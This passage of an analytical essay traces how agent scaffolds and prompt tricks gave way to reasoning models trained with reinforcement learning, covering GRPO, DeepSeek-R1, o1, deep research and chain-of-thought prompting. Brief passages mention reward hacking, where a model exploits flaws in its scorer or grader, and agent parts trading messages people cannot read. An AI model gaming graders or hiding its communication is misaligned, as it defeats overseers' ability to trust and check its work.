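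Chess is Sutton's first example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and in 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that combined search and learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, methods that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges.

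Early scaffolds look like another case. Instructions to plan, then act, then reflect come from people's ideas about their own thinking, and Sutton warns that building in "how we think we think" doesn't work in the long run. Herd's proposal is an especially clear example because he modelled it on the brain. He sketched a rule for difficult decisions in which the agent adds up scores for expected reward, risk and time pressure, and makes another prediction if the total is below 5. He admitted that such a rule was probably very arbitrary, but argued that people make complex decisions just as arbitrarily. Even if he is right about people, a threshold set by hand won't improve as computers get faster.

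But Sutton names two methods that can make use of almost unlimited computation, learning and search, and Tree of Thoughts uses search. It solved far more puzzles when it kept five candidates per step than when it kept one, so the extra computation improved its results. The chess system that beat Kasparov also relied on a search that engineers had built, with special hardware and software. Supporters of scaffolds can therefore cite the bitter lesson in their favor too, at least for scaffolds that search.

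The history of Go programs can fit both readings. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on reasoning models, discussed it in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned from human games, then used large-scale search while playing, and finally improved by playing against itself. Brown compared reasoning models to the search stage, since they also use a lot of computation before they answer. In AlphaGo a separate program ran the search, while a reasoning model writes out its own. Sutton's principle favours both over a system that hardly searches, but it doesn't settle whether the search should run in a separate program or in the model itself.

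It does suggest judging each part of a scaffold by whether it improves with more computation or only when a person redesigns it. Tree of Thoughts partly passes this test. The number of candidates can grow, but its developers chose the steps and scoring labels by hand for one game. A written procedure for fixing software bugs fails more clearly. The test mostly doesn't apply to tools and permissions, because a command line lets an agent act without prescribing how it should think.

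Sutton adds that the search for good solutions should be "by our methods, not by us". Engineers who try one scaffold after another are doing that search themselves. In 2023, with the bitter lesson in mind, Cotton-Barratt suggested letting language models do it instead. A model proposes many scaffolds that people can read, a program tests them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. This uses more computation as it becomes available. It might also be more efficient than searching through every possible design, because a model has learned from human writing which kinds of structure tend to work. He compared this to evolution, which settled early on DNA and then built on it quickly, whether or not DNA was the best choice.

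This answers the objection that scaffolds can't benefit from more computation, but it doesn't show that they benefit more than models do. The relevant comparison is between spending a given amount of computation on searching for scaffolds and spending it on training. Cotton-Barratt gave reasons why the search could compete, but no measurements. He also accepted that if developers selected purely for performance, the parts of an agent might begin to exchange messages that people can't read. Developers would then have to insist on readable designs, which might perform worse.

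### Which arrives first?

Scaffolds can be useful even if end-to-end training eventually produces better agents. In the exchange between Habryka and Christiano, another participant cited Voyager as a scaffold that clearly worked. The same person agreed that an agent trained end to end could do better, but pointed out that such training is expensive. For many tasks, someone will build an ugly scaffold that does the job passably before anyone has trained a model for it. Running a model many times on one task also costs little compared with training a better one.

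A simple calculation shows when this argument holds. Suppose training costs T and the trained model then costs a per run, while a scaffold costs B to build and b per run, with b larger than a. The scaffold is cheaper as long as the number of runs N satisfies

N < (T − B) / (b − a)

Suppose training a model costs $1 million and each run costs $0.04, while a scaffold costs $20,000 to build and $0.74 per run, which is what Tree of Thoughts cost per puzzle. The scaffold is cheaper for up to 1.4 million runs, more than most specialised uses will need. But if the same training also serves 99 other uses, each use's share of the training cost is $10,000. That is less than the cost of building the scaffold, so the trained model is cheaper from the first run.

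Whether scaffolding lasts depends mainly on how well training carries over from one task to another. If developers had to train separately for every task, scaffolds would be the sensible choice for most tasks. General training removes much of that advantage, except for tasks so new or unusual that the training doesn't help with them yet. Habryka accepted Voyager as a good example, though he wondered whether it succeeded mostly because outsiders could prompt GPT-4 but couldn't train it. He guessed that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would use a lot of reinforcement learning and a little scaffolding that hardly mattered.

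By 2024, AutoGPT had raised $12 million and many start-ups were trying to sell similar scaffolded agents, but few people could name one that worked well. Some concluded that language models couldn't cope with unfamiliar situations. Others thought models needed to be far more reliable at each step to complete long chains of subgoals, which fits with how errors compound. Still others suggested that models had too few examples of hard thinking to learn from, because people rarely write down the steps.

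Herd thought GPT-4 might have been just short of the ability that scaffolds need, and expected its successor to show whether this was right. The idea of a threshold has some support. Tree search helped GPT-4 and harmed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and Brown told Latent Space that a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess if it thought for a thousand years. But Herd's proposed test is flawed, because a stronger model should do better in any scaffold, including the minimal loop. Agents that start to work when a new model arrives support Herd's view only if the elaborate scaffold's advantage over the minimal one has also grown.

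Herd himself became less confident that scaffolds would win. He had earlier feared that they wouldn't work. In 2024 he feared that they wouldn't work quickly and easily enough to become the dominant approach, and that developers would instead use reinforcement learning to build planning and reasoning into the model. This is a more serious problem for scaffolds than the claim that they are useless, because it could happen even if nearly everything in his original argument is right.

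Brown made the strongest version of this claim in 2025, when he told Latent Space that "the ideal harness is no harness" and called harnesses a crutch that models would eventually not need. His main evidence was that engineers had built complicated systems that called GPT-4o many times to make it reason, and reasoning models then did the same work from a single question. In many ways, the extra structure made reasoning models worse. He expected the scaffolds being built around reasoning models to be "washed away by scale" as well, along with routers, programs that choose which model handles each request.

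Brown applied this to evaluation too. When people began testing models on the video game Pokémon, he opposed giving OpenAI's models a special scaffold for it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 didn't get very far without one, but he was fine with that because he thought developers should respond to a poor score by making the model better at everything.

His practical advice was more moderate than the slogan. He said a scaffold that improves a product today is worth having, but developers shouldn't spend six months on something they may throw away six months later. He preferred work that keeps its value when a new model arrives, such as collecting data for fine-tuning. That advice would allow people to keep building scaffolds for whatever the current model can't yet do, even if hardly any of them lasted.

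As a forecast, Brown's argument generalizes from a single case. Reasoning models replaced code that directed deliberation, an ability developers could train. That case gives much less reason to expect models to replace code that connects them to the world, and Brown didn't seem to expect it either. He was happy for a chess-playing model to have a tool that checks whether a move is legal, but he objected to letting it make an illegal move and then take it back. He explained that a robot that breaks something can't undo the damage, although it would be fine for the robot to try the movement in a simulation first. Both the simulation and the move checker would run outside the model.

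## How did deliberation move into the model?

The change that Brown described began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts were earlier attempts to produce the same behaviour with prompts and outside code.

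On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar scores, and described its method at length in *DeepSeek-R1*.

### Learning from final answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, by giving it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but didn't specify how to reason. A program checked each answer by comparing it with the known result or by running tests on the code. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for following the required format, but not directly for planning, checking its work or backtracking.

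The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at a question with one another. For each question the model writes a group of 16 answers. Each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, which GRPO converts into a weight:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers also get the same format reward, the weights don't change, because the mean rises by the same amount.

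The weights depend on how hard the question is for the model at that moment.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to weight | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to weight |

The method gives a rare success a large weight, but the model learns nothing from questions it always fails or always solves. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

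GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model. It maximises

J = average over i of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising a good answer's probability past the upper limit doesn't increase the objective. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which let the model change a great deal over the run.

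Training with these formulas can produce backtracking, even though they have no term for it, because the weight applies to the whole answer. If the model starts the earlier Game of 24 puzzle with 4 + 9, finds that 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24, then goes back and solves it another way, its chain earns the same reward as one that was right from the start. Training makes all of the chain's text more likely, including the words where the model abandons its first attempt.

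A habit like checking can spread even when most of the answers that include it are wrong. In an invented example, 8 of the 16 answers include a check and 3 of those are correct, while only 1 of the other 8 is. The average weight is (3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58) / 8, or about +0.29, for answers with a check and about −0.29 for those without one, so checking becomes more common. The same arithmetic can reinforce a useless habit that happens to accompany correct answers, and DeepSeek found that R1 sometimes reasoned too long about simple questions.

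### What R1-Zero learned

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, until it was using hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore and revise its solutions. DeepSeek found that words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy improved most on the hardest problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels reached at least 90% early in training.

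DeepSeek highlighted what it called an "aha moment". Partway through training, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. It had rarely used the word "wait" early in training, but used it far more often after step 8,000.

That surge is weaker evidence of a sudden discovery than it looks. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and attributes a jump in length and accuracy to this change. The higher limit may also explain part of the increase in second thoughts.

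The base model's training data also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that it contained a large amount of reasoning text. To test whether such data was essential, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version of the same model. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without examples from o1. But the gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's, and the model was also far smaller, so the experiment doesn't show how much R1-Zero's performance depended on such data.

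The base model's size mattered. In DeepSeek's early experiments, two small general models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and made no meaningful progress on the AIME. A model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) reached 47.0% through reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead. For smaller models, at least, learning deliberation from a stronger model's outputs worked better than developing it through reinforcement learning.

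DeepSeek estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost $202,000, assuming $2 per hour for each processor and excluding the base model. Cotton-Barratt had guessed that a round of reflection and retraining might cost at least $100 million. The first large gain cost about one five-hundredth of that, though it came from training on questions with known answers, and his proposal was broader.

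Outside search still helped after deliberation moved into the model. A majority vote among 16 answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. A vote among 64 raised o1's from 74% to 83%, and picking from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. OpenAI also entered a version of o1, trained further on programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. Choosing the submissions with the help of tests and a scoring function earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for random choices. These scaffolds left the reasoning to the model, but collected independent attempts and selected among them. A single chain of thought can't do this, because everything in it builds on the same earlier text.

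### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek had first tried two methods that specify more of the reasoning process. One was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step instead of only the final answer. In principle this gives much more precise feedback, since a chain with one bad step in twenty loses credit only for that step. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons why it failed in practice. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, models are unreliable at judging whether a step is correct, and people can't do it at the necessary scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit flaws in the scorer (reward hacking), and retraining the scorer takes more compute.

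The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo had used in Go. DeepSeek divided answers into parts and used a value model, which estimates how promising a partial answer is, to choose which ones to extend. It then trained both the value model and the model that writes the answers on the solutions the search found, and planned to repeat the cycle. Text can continue in far more ways than a board game can, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each partial answer, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The cycle also depended on improving the value model, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that scored partial answers accurately. GRPO avoids this difficulty because it scores only finished answers and compares each with the group's average.

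These results help explain why Tree of Thoughts did so well on the Game of 24 without becoming a general method. Unlike most reasoning, that puzzle has clear steps that a program can check exactly. DeepSeek says both methods can still help at test time, when a model is choosing among candidate answers or searching with an existing value model. Its evidence against them comes from one team's failed attempts, which is much weaker than evidence from a controlled comparison.

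The training that did work still relied on a program outside the model to check R1's answers, although R1 doesn't need one when someone uses it. The checker had moved from the scaffold to the training process, which limits the kinds of deliberation a model can learn this way. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, up from 39.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary model V3, but only 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 42.0%. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they take a long time to evaluate.

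Tasks without a clear right answer are harder still. For general requests, DeepSeek used a reward model trained to judge helpfulness. During training, the reward rose while performance on programming problems fell, so DeepSeek kept that part of the training short.

### Training with tools in the loop

R1 did all its reasoning in text and couldn't use a calculator or a search engine. Guo, Yang and colleagues expected the next version of the model to fix this, because they thought a training environment with tools would not be hard to build (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025, the journal version of the paper).

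In such an environment, the model trains on whole runs of the agent loop, and a grader scores the final answer of each run. GRPO would apply the weight for that score to everything the model wrote during the run, including its decision to stop. In the earlier example of the program that adds up prices, runs that end before testing the repair would fail more often, so their average weight would be lower, and the model would learn to run the test without a scaffold requiring it.

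OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach its models o3 and o4-mini how and when to use tools. When asked how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, o3 can search for utility data, write a program to make a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. If the first search finds too little, o3 can search again. With access to Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME and o3 98.4%. OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, since a computer makes the exam considerably easier.

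Deep research, an OpenAI agent that browses the web and writes a report with citations, took the method further. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, the agent learned to plan and carry out a search through end-to-end reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. It even learned to search, click and scroll this way, according to *Deep research*, OpenAI's account of the system's safety testing. Some of the training tasks had known answers, while a reasoning model graded the open-ended ones against a written list of criteria.

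Grading with criteria allows training on tasks that a simple program can't check. But an agent can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task well, the same risk DeepSeek faced with its helpfulness model. DeepSeek found model graders reliable mainly when they compared a short answer with a known one.

A member of OpenAI's deep research team said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that reinforcement learning would probably be "a critical part of how the most powerful agents get built". The team had a product to promote, but others took up the idea. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025), an open research project, uses reinforcement learning to train single agents that choose when to search or run code. It notes that research suits this approach because an agent can call its tools in almost any order. An agent that sends emails or operates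 a computer often can't undo a step, so trying things out and changing course is riskier.

Models trained this way do the work that AutoGPT's planning loop did. In deep research, the model decides what to look for next and when it has enough information. The browser, the Python sandbox and the loop that returns the results are still outside the model.

### Several voices in one chain

Some scaffolds have several copies of a model debate a question, and reasoning models may have learned to do something similar within a single chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning of R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with that of ordinary models on 8,262 problems. A separate language model labelled passages that contained a question and its answer, a change of perspective, a contradiction or a reconciliation of two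 views.

On the same problems and after adjusting for length, R1's chains were 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. In one task, the models had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The labelling model identified seven perspectives in R1's chain and only one in V3's. One of R1's perspectives proposed livelier wording, and another objected that "deep-seated" added an idea not in the original.

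To test whether this behaviour helps, Kim and colleagues studied a small model trained on R1's outputs. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model worked on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle similar to the Game of 24. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed the pattern instead. In another experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same puzzle and rewarded only correct answers and proper format. Questions and disagreements still became more common, much as reflective words had in R1-Zero.

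Dialogue also made learning faster. Models first trained on written conversations reached 38% after 40 steps of further training, compared with 28% for models first trained on ordinary solutions to the same problems. A version without either kind of initial training eventually caught up, so for this model the conversations sped up improvement more than they raised its limit. But for a second small model the gap widened, to 40% against 18% by step 150.

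These experiments show that interrupting and questioning a line of thought can improve it, but they give less support to the idea that a chain of thought contains a society. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening an unrelated one, so most of the large gain came from the particular pattern for surprise. Strengthening that pattern also made the model verify its results more often. An "Oh!" may therefore work like R1-Zero's "wait", as a cue to check again, without any distinct personality behind it. Kim and colleagues found that the labelling model estimated the number of speakers well in transcripts of human debates, but its estimates for a single model's text can't be checked in the same way, because that text has no true number of speakers.

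The finding doesn't vindicate the older debate scaffolds either. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a debate among copies of a model did worse than a majority vote over the same number of answers. The copies disagreed because a prompt told them to review one another, whether or not that helped, whereas reinforcement learning in a reasoning model favours the kinds of disagreement that tend to lead to correct answers.

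### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning would remove the written steps. During a forward pass, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to choose one token. That choice discards most of the information in the hidden state. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a method called Coconut that skips the choice and feeds the hidden state back into the model as its next input. The model can do this several times before it writes anything.

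One attraction of reasoning in hidden states is efficiency, since much of a written chain is redundant. A hidden state may also represent several possibilities at once. In the Game of 24, for example, a written chain has to begin with either 13 − 9 or 10 − 4, while a hidden state could in principle keep both open. *The Latent Space* (2026), another survey, reports that Coconut's hidden states can encode several reasoning paths and so produce a form of breadth-first search. The model would then be searching much as Tree of Thoughts does, but without an external tree or written steps.

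Latent reasoning faces substantial difficulties. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a theoretical result that high certainty lets a model carry out latent steps precisely but makes it less likely to explore. GRPO is also a poor fit for the basic version of the method, which feeds a hidden state straight back into the model. GRPO learns from differences among sampled attempts, but the latent steps involve no sampling, so 16 attempts at a question would go through identical latent steps and differ only once the model began to write.

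In 2026, researchers were still working on basic questions about latent reasoning, which a model does without writing it out. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) is about models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, and *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) is about how to define and audit a latent thought. The models that made deliberation a trained skill, including o1, R1 and o3, all write out their reasoning as tokens. A model that reasoned silently would still have to produce a readable command each time it used a scaffold to do something.

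### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

Christiano and Habryka made their forecasts more than a year before o1, and the verdicts below involve some judgement.

| Forecast | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Christiano: answers that use chain of thought and tools will pull further ahead of immediate ones | Largely right on hard tasks |
| Christiano: 50% chance that splitting up tasks helps about as much as chain of thought | Scores the same either way |
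| Christiano: end-to-end training will make at most a marginal difference | Wrong |
| Christiano: models trained on task success will still use familiar steps and tools | Mostly right so far |
| Habryka: developers will do more end-to-end training and gain a lot from it | Right |
| Habryka: chain of thought will become less faithful, and hidden processes will replace it | No replacement so far; faithfulness is unsettled |

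Christiano was most clearly wrong about end-to-end training, which he expected to matter less than training on human ratings. Rewarding correct answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points, while DeepSeek's last training stage, which added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, raised R1's score on the same exam by less than 2 points. That last stage added 17 points on a benchmark of general conversation, so the comparison depends on the task. It also came after most of the reasoning training was complete. Even so, a 62-point gain can't reasonably be called "marginal". The evidence is less direct for the long, game-like tasks that Habryka had in mind, because R1-Zero answered single questions and used no tools.

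Christiano was right about written reasoning, although the main cause was the training he had discounted. OpenAI found that o1 kept getting more accurate as it spent more time thinking. Training on correct answers made replies much longer, although training on human ratings may have favoured short ones, as Habryka thought.

Christiano had also argued that models learned to reason by copying people, but the evidence for this is mixed. R1-Zero checks and reconsiders its work much as people do, and its base model was trained on plenty of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning may have taught it more about when to use strategies it already had than about new ones. If so, Christiano was partly right about where the strategies came from but underestimated how much a model could gain by learning to use them well.

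The reasoning looks familiar partly because developers worked to make it readable. R1-Zero, trained without that effort, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning and was often hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, that reward slightly lowered programming scores.

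## Is the decline of prompt engineering a good precedent?

Prompt engineering is the search for wording that gets better answers from a model without changing the model. Early models showed some abilities only in response to clever wording. Developers then trained models to show those abilities without it, and much of the clever wording stopped being useful. People who expect models to absorb scaffolds can argue that training should make scaffolds unnecessary too, because scaffolds such as Tree of Thoughts also got more out of a model than a plain question did.

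The decline of prompt engineering is a good precedent only if scaffolds do the same kind of thing as prompt tricks. Training can turn an ability that a trick draws out into a habit, because the model already has that ability. But when a scaffold gives the model something it lacks, such as the contents of a file, there is no existing ability for training to turn into a habit.

### One phrase from 2022 to 2026

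The best-known trick is the phrase "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put it after each question and let the model continue. They then included the model's reasoning in a second prompt and asked for the final answer. Compared with prompting a version of GPT-3 to answer immediately, adding the phrase raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

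The phrase "Let's think step by step" contains no information about any of the problems, so the improvement had to come from something the model could already do. Kojima and colleagues wrote of abilities "hidden inside" the models. They tried 15 other wordings on MultiArith. The single word "First," scored 77.3%, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than no phrase. Wording helped when it led the model to write out a solution. It made little difference for small models, presumably because they had less of the underlying ability.

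Within a year, the phrase had stopped helping with some arithmetic. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT how many red blocks are in a tower of 32 if 4 blocks are blue, twice as many are yellow and the rest are red. Two older models each gave a wrong number in one short sentence. ChatGPT set up an equation without being told to and correctly found 20 red blocks. Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of asking ChatGPT questions from several benchmarks.

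| Task | Immediate answer | Question alone | Question with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44% | 76% | 74% |
| MultiArith | 79% | 92% | 96% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 1% | 3% | 70% |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 31% | 28% | 59% |

On GSM8K, the phrase no longer helped because ChatGPT wrote out its reasoning without it. The reasoning itself still helped as much as before. Compared with an immediate answer, reasoning after the phrase added 30.3 points for the older model and 30.4 for ChatGPT. On the letter task, ChatGPT didn't reason unprompted, and the phrase still made a huge difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on arithmetic questions paired with an instruction to reason step by step. They couldn't see the training data, so this is a guess, but it would explain why the model absorbed the trick for some tasks and not for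 others.

The newest measurements show how much the benefit of the chain-of-thought phrase depends on what it is compared with. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) obtained direct answers in two ways. They either asked the model for its final answer without any working, or wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. The most accurate model they tested was Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, the phrase improved its score by 16.0 points over the answers that were cut short, but by only 2.7 over those it was asked to give without working. Despite that request, 79% of the model's answers ran past 16 tokens. A second model checked a sample of 80 of Qwen4-Max's long answers to mathematics questions and found reasoning in every one.

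Some models no longer have a non-reasoning mode to compare with. OpenAI, for example, doesn't let users turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, though it does in some smaller models. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt does little in a model that always reasons. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI told users of its o-series reasoning models to avoid the phrase because training had already built that behaviour in. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) cites a comparison on programming tasks in which reasoning models often did at least as well with a plain request as with a structured prompt.

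Asking a model to reason can still make a large difference. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of a spatial reasoning test. But it lowered several other models' scores. At the highest level, 11 of 13 models produced far fewer answers in the required data format when asked to reason, apparently because their reasoning used up tokens they needed for the answer.

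### How training replaces wording

A model that has learned only to predict text treats a prompt as the start of a document. "Let's think step by step" makes a worked solution a likely continuation. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, can make a worked solution likely without the phrase, but only if the examples include reasoning. Kojima and colleagues' main model had been instruction-tuned, but without a focus on multi-step problems, and it still needed the phrase. *The CoT Collection* (2023) describes training two small models on written chains of thought, which improved their accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning tasks by 4.3% and 2.6%. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 reasoned in writing by default when given reasoning problems.

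A short calculation shows why the phrase lost its value. Let F be a model's accuracy when it answers immediately, C its accuracy when it reasons first, and w the share of questions on which it reasons without the phrase. Without the phrase, its accuracy is wC + (1 − w)F. If the phrase makes it reason every time, accuracy rises to C, so the gain is

C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

Ariel and colleagues use this formula as a correction, estimating w as the share of answers longer than 16 tokens. For Qwen4-Max, it gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The estimate of w is rough because a long answer may contain no reasoning, and the correction didn't help on HotpotQA, where many correct answers are long names.

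As w approaches 1, the phrase stops helping, even if reasoning itself helps more than ever. Ariel and colleagues found signs of this across 29 smaller models. On GSM8K, the more accurate models gained less from chain of thought than the others when the baseline was asking for a direct answer, but more when the baseline was forcing one. Many models reasoned even when asked for a direct answer, so the first result doesn't show that stronger models need reasoning less.

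Scaffold gain can mislead in the same way. If a model has learned to run tests in the minimal loop, a scaffold that requires tests will add little to its score, even though running them may matter as much as before.

Reinforcement learning can also raise C, which a phrase in a prompt can't do. Throughout R1-Zero's training, its prompt included an instruction to reason, yet its AIME score rose by 62 points. No known wording had produced that improvement, so training did more for deliberation than replace the prompting trick.

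Prompting still has practical advantages. Anyone can try a phrase in a few seconds, while training requires access to the model and either good examples or a way to score answers. A prompt is also easier to undo than a trained habit. When Ariel and colleagues told models not to show any working "under any circumstances", about a third of the answers on GSM8K were still long. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that the old trick of telling a model to reason step by step may also interfere with a specialised mathematics model's usual way of reasoning.

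### What prompts are still for

In 2023, Cotton-Barratt distinguished prompt knowledge that would carry over to later models from tricks specific to one generation of models. He argued that even a perfect predictor of human writing could continue a prompt in countless ways, so people would still need to steer it towards the text they wanted. Tricks that make up for the weaknesses of current models might not last. "Let's think step by step" was mostly such a trick, because it made up for models' failure to reason when a problem required it.

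The distinction has held up well, but it is harder to apply to models trained as assistants. A pure text predictor needs some sign that an expert is writing, since most people who write about a subject aren't experts. Developers train assistants to give good answers by default, which should make such signs less important. Yet The Decoder reports that role definitions, which people had dismissed as outdated, are back at the top of the prompt structure that OpenAI recommends for GPT-5.5.

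OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* otherwise follows the distinction closely. It recommends stating the desired outcome, the standard of success, the constraints and the available evidence, and leaving out step-by-step directions unless the exact path matters. For example, it recommends telling a customer service agent to base its decision on the company's policy and the customer's account, complete any permitted action before replying, and ask for the smallest missing piece of information. It advises against telling the agent to inspect one thing, then another, then compare every field and think of every exception. OpenAI explains that old prompts often specify too much because earlier models needed more help to stay on track.

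Rudyk and colleagues provide some experimental support. They tested three pairs of older and newer models on 195 programming tasks, comparing several prompts with a plain request. For all three newer models, an instruction to explain the answer step by step reduced the average number of tasks solved by 1% to 4%. When the same instruction came with correct and faulty worked examples, the number rose by 6% to 12%. Two examples without the instruction raised it by 2% to 12%. Examples can show what a vague task description leaves out, which may be why they still helped. But the newest of these models date from 2024, and one pair compares a small model with one more than 17 times its size, so that pair's results may have more to do with size than with age.

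Anthropic's recent experience also fits. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Most of those instructions were unnecessary for that kind of work. The result is much weaker evidence about how much the user's own request matters, because an evaluation normally comes with a task already written out.

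Users still have to supply information the model doesn't have. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* warns that very specific instructions can keep the model on a path it should abandon, but very vague ones lead it to default to common industry practice, which may be wrong for the task. A better model may choose better defaults, but it can't account for a particular team's different practices unless it has some way to find out about them. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says the model does even better when users provide context and write down their repeatable processes. OpenAI has also published new prompting advice for the GPT-6.2 family. Both companies have an interest in making their models sound easy to use, so their continued advice on prompting is fairly good evidence that prompts still matter.

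### Comparing prompt tricks with the five jobs

Of the jobs scaffolding does, directing a model's deliberation is the most like a prompt trick. Telling a model to plan first or criticise a draft adds no facts about the task, and reasoning models have learned to do both without being told. The comparison is imperfect, though, because majority voting still improved R1-Zero's accuracy after it had learned to deliberate.

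In the other four jobs, a scaffold combines decisions that a model can learn to make with things a model can't provide. *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, a short history of reasoning methods, makes the same distinction.

| Job | What training can teach the model | What it still needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Directing deliberation | When to plan, check or change approach | Separate attempts to choose from |
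| Managing context and memory | What to keep and what to look up | Storage beyond the context window |
| Connecting to tools | Which tool to use, and when | The tool and the code that runs it |
| Checking results and limiting permissions | The habit of testing its work | Test results, and limits it can't ignore |
| Running calls in parallel | How to divide up a task | Code that starts the other runs |

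Calculation shows the difference clearly, because the step-by-step phrase helped most there. *To CoT or not to CoT?* found that chain of thought mainly helps models carry out computations and manipulate symbols, but that models with tools do this better still. Training can make a model write out a long calculation unasked, but running a program is often more reliable, and the model needs something to run the program.

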